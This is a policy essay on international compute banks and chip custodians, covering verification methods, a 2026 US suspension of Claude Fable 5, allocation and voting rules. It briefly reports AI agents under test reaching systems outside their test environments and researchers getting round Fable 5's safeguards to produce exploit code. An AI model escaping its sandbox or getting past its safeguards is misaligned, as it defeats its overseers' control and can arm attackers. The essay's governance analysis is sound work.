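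The simplest extra protection is to give each tenant its own racks and network. The World Economic Forum recommends separating tenants physically as well as in software, logging every access request, and having a joint commission regularly review the records. It also recommends that operators rehearse moving a tenant's work to another site, since a tenant can't rely on a right to leave that nobody has tested. The separation must keep outsiders out of a tenant's systems and also keep the tenant's AI systems from reaching anything outside them, because in 2026 AI agents under test reached systems outside their test environments.

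Secrecy also makes the bank's own job harder, because if the seal works perfectly, staff cannot tell whether the ministry is reading scans or training something else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial solution in which two parties inspect and agree on a program, then run it on inputs that each keeps private. For example, a developer could supply a model and an evaluator could supply a set of dangerous questions. Both would see the score without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model's weights. This works for checks specified in advance, but it leaves open how much secrecy users are entitled to, which is a question of rights as well as engineering.

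### Who can stop a run

Stopping a job inside the facility is technically easy. The bank's staff could suspend the user's account, as cloud companies do every day, or switch off the power. It is harder to decide who may order a shutdown and what happens if nobody does.

Chips with expiring licences stop working unless the licences are renewed. That suits a custodian, because a communication failure or a deadlock among the governments would halt a training run that might be dangerous. For the health ministry, the same deadlock would shut down the scanners, which is the harm a reserve should prevent. A reserve should let approved work continue until an authorised person stops it, and should give the tenant enough notice to move elsewhere.

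A remote shutdown switch also gives power to whoever controls it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote shutdown as needing further technical research and as politically speculative, since many states would see it as a threat to their sovereignty. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants. States might more easily accept a switch on chips bought by an international body than on chips in their own data centres, because they would be giving up less.

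### Checking the work inside

The IAEA compares states' reports with its inspectors' measurements and with open sources, so a state that makes a false declaration has to keep all three consistent to avoid detection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and discusses three at length.

Krawec rates a database of public information as the most feasible tool. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She gives a middle rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish incidents and test results beyond what the law requires. Itemised lists of all the hardware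 in a data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the authority to demand them.

That order would change inside an international facility. The bank would own the chips, or at least hold them, so a complete hardware list would be among the easiest checks. The public database would add very little, because staff could count the chips themselves.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for. Software can often distinguish AI training from other work by patterns in power use, network traffic and memory use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Even at that accuracy, the software would produce many false alarms. Suppose a facility ran 10,000 jobs a year, 100 of them undeclared training runs, and the software misclassified 5% of each group. It would catch 95 of the undeclared runs but also flag 495 of the other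 9,900 jobs, so about five in six flags would be false. Staff would need another way to investigate flagged jobs. The tests also used cooperative users, and nobody has measured how well the software works when people disguise their work.

A meter on each chip could count its operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software could alter them. Tampering is less of a concern in a building where the bank's own staff control that software.

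"Proof of training" is a method for checking how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. A checker then repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. This could expose a developer who declared a harmless run but carried out a different one, but the method is not yet provably secure or efficient enough for the largest runs.

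The table lists the main methods. The maturity ratings in the first three rows are Krawec's, and the rest come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The retrofitted meters have no rating; the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes them but does not rate them.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Announced models, known sites, shipments | Anything kept secret | High feasibility |
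| Voluntary reports | Incidents, test results, declared computing use | Whatever the developer leaves out | Medium feasibility |
| Hardware lists | Missing or extra chips, once inspectors compare the list with the machines | What the chips are doing | Low feasibility without an international body |
| On-site inspection | False declarations about a site | Changes between visits | Usable now |
| Cloud providers' records | Customers, chip-hours, network layout | Private clusters; jobs split between providers | Usable now |
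| Power monitoring | Large, steady loads | The difference between AI training and, say, climate modelling | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Training that a user has not declared | Work that a user has disguised | Usable now with cooperative users |
| Retrofitted power and network meters | Energy use and traffic between chips; tampering | The content of the computation | Not rated |
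| Location checks | Chips that have moved | What they do at the new place | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Gaps between chips made and chips declared | Chips that never entered the registry | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Total operations performed | The purpose of the operations | Needs research |
| Sealed execution with signed reports | Whether an agreed program ran | Some physical attacks; work across many chips on older designs | Needs research |
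| Proof of training | A false account of how a model came about | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research |
| Approval by several governments | Prevents unauthorised starts | Chips outside the system | Speculative |

The methods most useful for a treaty between rivals are mostly near the bottom of the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most important ones are six to eight years or more away. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret research may be further ahead. Experts also disagree widely about hardware checks between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

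No method in the table shows whether a model is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate for that, even for the model's own developers. The facility could confirm that a developer had run an agreed safety test and got a particular score, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was good.

### The compute that stays outside

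Gathering chips in one place makes almost every check on them cheaper. The same staff can count, meter and continuously watch them, much of it with existing equipment. But even perfect monitoring of one building doesn't show what happens in others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the system.

The most direct way to look for missing chips is to copy the IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material. An inspector starts with the number of chips that factories have made, then subtracts those in declared sites and those that owners have destroyed. The remainder is unaccounted for. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, so the number made should be reasonably easy to get.

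Even small errors in such an account would be serious. Roughly 20 million AI chips had been shipped by late 2025, so a 1% error would be 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. The wide range of smuggling estimates for China suggests that the error today would be much larger.

Location checks would help with chips that owners have agreed to register. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. A chip that stops replying could be in a secret cluster or broken.

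Satellites can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, and electricity records can reveal its load, but both work best for big sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. A run of that size would be very hard to detect next to an 87-megawatt cluster. A developer could also split a run among cloud companies. BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each, and 58 companies that did not share information might each see nothing unusual.

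Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can match the most advanced ones. If they can, an international custodian will depend heavily on whistleblowers to report secret projects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its four approaches to verification.

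A small international facility could help to check compute elsewhere, even if it held none of the world's frontier chips. Verifying a training run means repeating parts of it on a computer, and neither a developer nor a rival government would trust the other's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a scheme in which Yonadav Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Owners of private data centres would keep their machines, and inspectors would take records from them to test at the neutral site. That site would need far fewer chips than the data centres it checked, because it would repeat only samples of their work.

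## Who would get access, and on what terms?

Inspectors can only work where states let them in. Under several of the AI proposals, states would accept safety rules and monitoring in return for reliable access to AI or computing power.

### Safety rules in return for access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this trade. It uses "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to spread AI's economic and social benefits to other countries, and identifies three motives. Some supporters want faster growth in low- and middle-income countries. Others want those countries to have more control over a technology they now import. Governments of countries with leading AI companies may want export markets, allies and support for the rules they favour.

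A compute bank would probably need backing from all of these groups, and they would want different things from it. An aid agency would care about the price a hospital pays. A government seeking self-determination would want chips or weights that no foreigner could take back, while a leading AI state might want that power because it would bring influence. Dennis and colleagues note that pressure on a weaker state is a danger to people who want self-determination but may look like an advantage to people with geopolitical aims.

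Countries could share resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), access to finished systems, or money (such as part of the companies' profits). A compute bank shares resources, but a ministry with no model of its own would also need a finished system. Dennis and colleagues add that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if the market spreads AI quickly. People in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude when the study appeared, which weakens the case for subsidising everyday use. This availability matters less to the case for a back-up reserve, which is meant for countries that have commercial access but could lose it.

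For access to reward good conduct, someone must be able to withdraw it, but a hospital can't rely on access that could be withdrawn at will. The IAEA's fuel bank deals with this by setting its conditions in advance and letting the director general apply them. A compute bank could also give notice before withdrawing access, and keep a country's civilian services running while it investigated a complaint against that country's government.

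*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), which the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July 2026, makes the strongest claim for access. It proposes a narrow treaty on the loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The treaty would apply only to models that took at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and were also much more capable than earlier ones. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical standards and decide everything else for themselves. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject even this much unless access is "real, funded, and early". He bases this warning on experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose promise to share peaceful nuclear technology is widely seen in the Global South as poorly kept.

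The nuclear example supports only part of the argument. Nearly every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a promise was enough to get signatures, and the disappointment came later. Stauffacher could reply that governments that remember that promise will want something up front this time. That seems plausible, but the paper does not test it against what governments have said in negotiations.

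The leading powers might also ask why they need the consent of countries that cannot train a frontier model. One reason is that a state with cheap electricity and no AI companies of its own could undermine a treaty by hosting developers who wanted to escape it.

Stauffacher points out that donated hardware is useless to poorer countries without power, connections and engineers, and that roughly a third of humanity is still offline. The paper gives priority to adapting open models to local languages, laws and health systems, which costs a fraction as much as training a new model. It also recommends regional pools of compute, because no single low- or middle-income country can pay for a frontier training run.

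### From uranium rules to chip rules

Drafters can adapt the five conditions in the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* into rules for a back-up compute reserve, but they would have to resolve an open question about each one.

| Condition for uranium | Equivalent for computing power | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant | An exceptional event, such as a foreign government's order, has cut off computing power for a named public service | Which services count, and whether losing a model counts as well as losing chips |
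| The state cannot get uranium any other way | No other supplier can keep the service running | Whether an older or weaker model is an adequate substitute |
| The latest safeguards report found no diversion | The latest inspection found no forbidden use of compute | Who would inspect and report |
| The Board is not considering a safeguards problem in the state | No case is open against the state | How to stop a rival from opening a case just to block a request |
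| The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement | The state accepts monitoring | Whether monitors see only the borrowed chips or every large cluster in the country |

The IAEA faced a similar choice about how much to monitor. An early draft of its fuel bank's rules required states to have a safeguards agreement covering only the bank's own uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that this would have made states with nuclear weapons and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty eligible, whereas Russia's reserve was limited to states without nuclear weapons. The final rule requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

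A compute reserve could reasonably choose the narrower rule and inspect only the machines it lends. A ministry that borrows a few hundred chips to read medical scans poses little danger, and a demand to inspect every cluster in the country would put off many governments. But a government could move its hospitals' computing onto the bank's machines and use the chips this frees for a secret training run. A small reserve would free too few chips for this to matter much. A body that held most of the world's frontier compute would need the comprehensive rule.

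Countries that fail the conditions, or expect to, will call them unfair. When the IAEA's Board considered Britain's plan for guaranteed fuel contracts, Iran's ambassador called the plan's criteria "discriminative", according to GPS Daily's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal*. Britain's ambassador said the plan was entirely voluntary. Iran had no seat on the Board, so it could not vote on the plan.

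### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 foreign customers lost access to an American AI model overnight. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new Claude model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required an individual licence for any destination or foreign person "until further notice". Anthropic could not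 check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes this as a shutdown by the US government, which chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. That is right in effect, but the letter restricted only foreigners' access, and Anthropic shut the models down worldwide to comply. Leicht's other claims, that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies, are harder to establish. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

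The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account beside the company's. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official had accused Anthropic of "recklessness".

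Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws and could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

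On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the final letter reserves the right to impose the licence again. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

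### What a reserve could have done

Most foreign users of Fable 5 would not have met the conditions for using a back-up reserve. They had lost access to a model, but the chips they rented from cloud companies were still running. They could also switch to Anthropic's earlier models or to a competitor's. These might have been less capable, but Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few services could have come to depend on it. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, says disruption was minimal for this reason.

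A foreign agency that used Mythos 5 to protect a power grid would have had a better claim to access. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so a substitute might not have been good enough. But the same ability also made the model attractive to hostile intelligence services, so Washington would probably have been especially reluctant to let an international body grant access to it.

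The order also applied to people wherever they were, and fuel banks have no rule for that. A French engineer working in California would have lost access along with everyone in Paris. A bank whose members are states would have to decide whether France could apply on the engineer's behalf. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), one Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers.

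Spare chips would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5, because customers used it remotely and its weights, as Rozenshtein explains, never left Anthropic's servers. A compute bank could have offered only an open model, though that would have been a decent stopgap for many users.

For the bank to run Fable 5 itself, Anthropic would have had to deposit a copy of the weights before 12 June, because afterwards it needed a licence to give the models to any foreigner. The US government might still have claimed control over that copy, because the order covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Mondaq lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not one. The IAEA avoided such disputes by buying uranium that carried no conditions. A compute bank would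 need the developer and its government to agree in writing, on the day each model is released, that the bank can use it without conditions.

The bank would also have had to run the safeguards around the model. Anthropic uses separate filters to block dangerous requests, keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and updates the filters when someone finds a way past them. A bank that had the weights but not these safeguards would have offered a more dangerous product than the one the US government had restricted.

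In practice, only the US government could restore access. Lutnick signed the letters that imposed and eased the controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives had asked Lutnick who could restore access, by what criteria and how soon (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A court might have overturned the order, but the controls ended after 18 days. The director of a compute bank could have released chips, but could have released Fable 5 only if the bank already had the right to run it.

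That director would also have had to decide whether Fable 5 itself was safe, which was the point in dispute. The head of the IAEA faces no such decision, because nobody disputes that the uranium in Kazakhstan is fit for use. A bank that kept the model running would have given attackers a dangerous tool if Sacks was right, while a bank that followed the US government would have cut off its members over a minor fault if Anthropic was right. A bank that held models would therefore need its own experts, with permission to test a disputed model within days. A bank that held only chips and open models would not have to make such judgements.

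A reserve would have been much more useful if the order had covered all American cloud services, because a health ministry with its own model would then have lost only the machines to run it on.

### Sharing out scarce chips

An order like the one in June affects every foreign customer at once, so a compute bank could get all its requests on the same day. Suppose the bank had 100 member states with a combined population of four billion, and the fuel bank's budget of $150 million, which would buy about 4,500 H100-equivalents. An equal split would give each member 45 chips, while a split by population would give a country of ten million people 11.

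Quotas like these are predictable, so a ministry can plan around them. They also waste capacity, because some members will have no emergency and others will need far more than their share. Members could lend each other unused chips, though a rich country might then pay to borrow most of them.

Charging users is simpler, and the money would help cover running costs. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents costs around $700 million a year, or about 80 cents per chip-hour if it runs constantly. If only emergency users paid, and they needed the machines for 18 days a year, the price would be about $16 per chip-hour. Auctioning chip time would make access even harder for users with less money, since a commercial bank could probably outbid a children's hospital.

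Under merit review, experts read applications and choose the most valuable. This suits research, where a proposal can usually wait, but it is too slow for an emergency, when reviewers would also have to decide whether one country's tax office matters more than another's ambulance service.

A reserve for emergencies only would keep the chips for the people who need them most, but would leave them idle otherwise. It would also give every applicant a reason to call its problem an emergency. The most workable arrangement is probably for the bank to rent out its chips in normal times and take them back in a crisis. It would then give each affected member a small guaranteed share and allocate the rest to services on a list that members had agreed beforehand, such as hospitals and power grids. Loans would run for a fixed period, and the bank could reduce them when another member asked for help.

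The US government's decisions in June show what happens without agreed rules. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. An American official could easily defend that order, but any foreign government that relied on the model had no say in it.

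Public computing programmes already use some of these methods. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States award computing time to researchers largely through reviewed applications. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises chip rental for Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Stauffacher recommends the Indian programme as a template for other countries but gives no figures for its capacity, users or waiting times. All three programmes mainly serve users in their own territories, so they are useful guides to handling applications but much weaker evidence about whether governments in dispute would respect a common queue.

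An international custodian would have to ration chips every day. Its members would have no other source of frontier compute, so all of them would meet the fuel banks' condition that a state cannot get supplies elsewhere. The custodian would in effect decide how much frontier AI each country could have, and a mistake in the quotas could hold back a whole economy.

### The objection that a bank entrenches dependence

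Critics could object that a country that can borrow chips has less reason to build data centres, train engineers or support its own AI companies, and that after ten years it may be less able to manage alone than when it joined. The terms of access could also become a means of pressure. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

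After the June suspension, several European researchers argued for building more AI technology in Europe. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin, who said American models could be switched off at any time and Europe had to develop and run its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing, a reference to the aircraft maker that European countries built up together.

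The usual reply is that very few countries could do this. Leicht argues that no middle power could pay for a frontier project alone, and that even a coalition would have to withstand American pressure on trade and security. Europe lacks a frontier laboratory and the compute to train a frontier model. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said, in a statement collected by the Science Media Center and quoted by The Decoder, that the French AI company Mistral had fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe also lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute would rather secure access to American models through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

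The reply is convincing for frontier models but less so for the ordinary services a reserve would protect. A country that can't train a competitor to Fable 5 may still be able to run an open model for its hospitals on a modest cluster of its own. Stauffacher usefully distinguishes between controlling infrastructure and being able to train frontier models. Countries can seek control of infrastructure while cooperating internationally, but the ambition to train frontier models creates the competition that makes states reluctant to accept safety rules.

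A small reserve need not discourage countries from building national clusters, since 11 chips for a country of ten million could hardly replace one. Its rules could also require members to keep a working copy of each essential model and rehearse moving it, which would leave them better prepared even if they never borrowed from the reserve. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy similarly describes digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, without having to be self-sufficient.

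The objection is much stronger against international custody. A country would have to give up its frontier chips, or the right to buy them, and would have nothing to fall back on if the custodian excluded it. Key compares Britain's position in AI with its existing reliance on American technical support for its nuclear missiles. Britain accepted that reliance on one close ally for one weapon, but under custody it would rely on an international body for technology that its banks, hospitals and armed forces might all use.

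Even a modest reserve would rely on companies to keep publishing open models, because most members would have no other models to run. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on this, and wants Europe to have several model developers of its own. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public infrastructure, and cites Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. A reserve could store and maintain copies of such models. This would probably cost far less than the reserve's chips, and members could keep using the copies after the chips wore out.

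## Who would govern it, and by what right?

Whoever runs a reserve would have to choose which models it keeps and which applicants it turns away. An international custodian would make much bigger decisions, such as whether a company in California may train its next model. Whether anyone should accept those decisions depends on who agreed to set up the custodian, who controls its votes, and who can hold its managers accountable for mistakes.

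An agency can have its members' consent without giving each of them a vote on every decision. Every member of the IAEA consented to its rules by joining, but only 35 of about 180 members sit on its Board of Governors at any one time. Iran could complain about Britain's plan for guaranteed fuel contracts but had no vote on it. Even a member with a vote may have no way to overturn a bad decision.

### Who has agreed to anything so far

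A state that joins a back-up reserve consents fairly freely, because it loses nothing by staying out. A custody scheme is harder to refuse, because states that stayed out would lose their chip imports under MAGIC, and under MIRI's draft they could face sanctions for breaking a treaty they had not signed.

Most countries have had little part in writing the rules for AI so far. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group appointed by the secretary-general, examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries were party to none of them.

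Most states also remain outside two newer groupings. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Even if no country signed both, about 140 of the UN's 193 members had signed neither in their own name. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 2024 count, which covered different initiatives.

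They did get a seat at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up by consensus, and 163 countries sent delegations. But a seat there carries little power. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China and does not create a supranational regulator. Tanner and colleagues add that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

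### Compute at the Global Dialogue

The agenda for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance included building high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two co-chairs listed computing power in their summary among the "persistent divides" that shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, but did not mention a shared facility in any of them.

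Some delegates came closer to the idea, according to an unofficial, machine-generated transcript from the United Nations. Pakistan's minister warned of a permanent two-tier order in which power gathers around those who control frontier compute, models and data. The minister wanted emerging economies to help design "compute access frameworks" and spoke of co-ownership, but favoured many overlapping schemes and explicitly rejected a single institution that issues solutions from the top. That approach would suit one or more reserves much better than a global custodian.

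Oman's delegate offered the country as something like a safe haven for AI systems, citing its political neutrality, submarine cables and green energy. Oman plans several linked data-centre hubs of more than a gigawatt each. Iran's strikes on data centres in the neighbouring UAE have made the offer harder to accept.

Before the meeting, governments, companies, academics and campaigners sent more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A reserve would therefore offer governments something they have asked for, and custody would address safety, which other groups ranked higher than governments did.

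*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reaches a similar view from the delegations' statements. Countries were split on human rights and said very little about where to deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. According to the post, access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

In February the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The fund would be 20 times the budget of the nuclear fuel bank, but not quite enough to buy one cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at the Los Lunas price.

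Two alliances of campaign groups from the Global South went further than most governments. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* adds that they asked for publicly available computing resources and a fairer division of decision-making power.

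Chatham House suggests a less ambitious route, in which interested countries form coalitions and pool their computing resources and expertise. Such a coalition would govern only what its members contributed, so it would not need worldwide consent. A custodian would also govern compute belonging to others, so it would need a much wider mandate than a General Assembly resolution to hold a conference would provide.

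### How existing bodies divide the votes

The IAEA's system for choosing its Board of Governors favours members with the most advanced nuclear technology. The outgoing Board picks 13 of the 35 governors, mainly from those countries, and the General Conference, where every member sits, elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. An AI agency built this way would probably always have an American and a Chinese governor, but neither could block a decision alone.

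Each member state of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sends two delegates to its council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, according to an earlier Chatham House essay on a possible "CERN for AI". The two share a single vote, and the council decides by simple majority. Richer members pay more towards the laboratory but get no extra votes. This arrangement is easier to accept in particle physics than in a compute bank, where an outvoted member could lose computing that its hospitals depend on.

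At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mostly on the subscription it pays, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. Some major decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about a sixth, can block them alone. A compute bank with this rule would find it easier to attract rich donors, but the countries most likely to borrow from it would have the least say.

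A nine-member High Authority held most of the daily power in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. It decided by majority, and its members could not take instructions from the governments that had appointed them. Ministers from the six member states had to approve some of the most important decisions. An assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole Authority, and a court could annul its decisions.

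The Multi-Sovereign strategy borrows this model because a small executive can act quickly. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the High Authority regulated prices, subsidies and mergers but left the mines and steelworks with their owners, whereas the strategy's organisation would take charge of the chips themselves. The six countries also shared a continent, and all had elected parliaments that could supply the assembly. Neither condition would hold for an agency that included both the United States and China.

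### Refusing one member under four rules

Suppose a compute bank has 100 members, including the United States and China. Inspectors report that one member has used borrowed machines to train a forbidden model, and its government denies the charge. The members, including the accused, then vote on whether to refuse it further access, and can do so by a simple majority.

With one vote per state, any 51 members can refuse a state access. The rule protects small countries from the great powers but not from one another, and an unpopular government could lose its access over a dispute unrelated to compute. CERN's council made a comparable decision in March 2022, when it suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Few people would call the suspension unfair, but it was a response to the war rather than to anything Russia had done at the laboratory.

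A veto for the largest powers would protect those powers and their allies. The United States, for example, could keep an accused ally's access open whatever the inspectors had found. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of protection in 1946.

The donations to the IAEA's fuel bank are a good test of allocating votes by contribution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the US government each pledged about a third of the money, so a private charity and one government would together hold about two-thirds of the votes. If the charity had no vote, the United States would have just under half and would need only one other donor's support to refuse any borrower. Countries that had given nothing, including most of the likely borrowers, would have no vote.

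If votes were allocated by compute held, the United States could outvote all 99 other members combined, because it has about three-quarters of the total. It could still decide alone if decisions required a two-thirds majority. Requiring an 85% majority would prevent that, but the United States could still block any decision.

| Voting rule | Accused state with few friends | Accused ally of the United States | The United States itself |
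|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any 51 members can refuse it | Any 51 members can refuse it | Any 51 members can refuse it |
| Veto for the largest powers | A majority can refuse it if no great power objects | Nobody can refuse it without American consent | Safe, if it may vote on its own case |
| Votes by contribution, as in the fuel bank, governments only | The United States and one other donor can refuse it | Practically all the other donors must unite to refuse it | Practically all the other donors must unite to refuse it |
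| Votes by compute held | The United States can refuse it alone | Nobody can refuse it without American consent | Safe |

Allocating votes by compute has other faults. Members would have to agree whether to count compute by location or by ownership. Every new data centre would bring more votes, which would encourage the race that custody is supposed to end. Once members had handed their chips to a custodian, they would have none left to count, so votes would have to be based on what each had handed over years earlier.

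Refusing a country access could require a double majority, with the votes of both 51 members and the donors of more than half the money. This would prevent a large donor, or a group of small states that had paid nothing, from cutting off a country alone. But either the members or the donors could block a refusal, so an accused country would often keep its access. For a reserve that lends a few hundred chips to hospitals, wrongly allowing access is safer than wrongly refusing it. A custodian trying to stop a dangerous training run would want the opposite rule, under which the run stops unless enough members vote to let it continue.

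A reserve could also avoid most of these votes by letting its director apply conditions fixed in advance, as the fuel bank does. The members would still have to vote on the conditions and on who becomes director.

### Making the managers answer for mistakes

A vote every few years is a weak check on people making day-to-day decisions. The UN advisory body wrote in 2024 that accountability in AI governance was "often notable for its absence". The suspension of Fable 5 two years later fits that description, since the US government's final letter left no route of appeal.

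An international agency could easily do better on paper. If it refused a member's request, it could give written reasons within days and let the member appeal to a panel that does not report to the director. The panel would need a short deadline, because a hospital that relies on the compute can't wait months for a ruling. The arbitrators under Luxembourg's data-embassy treaty have no such deadline. Members would also need the power to dismiss the director, as the European Coal and Steel Community's assembly could dismiss its High Authority.

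Only governments can use these remedies. A patient or researcher who lost out because of the agency's decision would have no standing in a body whose members are states, unless its founders granted it.

Secrecy rules such as MAGIC's have a good purpose, since a leaked model could be dangerous, but they would make a custodian especially hard to hold to account. A safety engineer who thought the director was hiding an accident would need a lawful way to report it, for example to an inspector whom the members appoint and the director can't remove. Members would also have to give that inspector enough technical staff to understand the report.

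### The objection to a single custodian

The strongest argument against custody is that if one body held most of the world's frontier compute, whoever took control of that body would also control the technology. A great power might take control through votes, money or spies, or the agency's own leaders might do so from inside with the help of the best AI systems in existence.

Companies could also gain influence over a compute bank, though less visibly. The essay on a CERN for AI warns that big technology firms could come to influence a public laboratory, because their research is far ahead of the public sector's and they hold information it needs. The essay argues that CERN's many member states protect it from special interests. That argument is reasonable for formal decisions but less convincing for daily ones, because 100 delegates with equal votes could all depend on advice from engineers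 who came from the same three companies and hope to go back.

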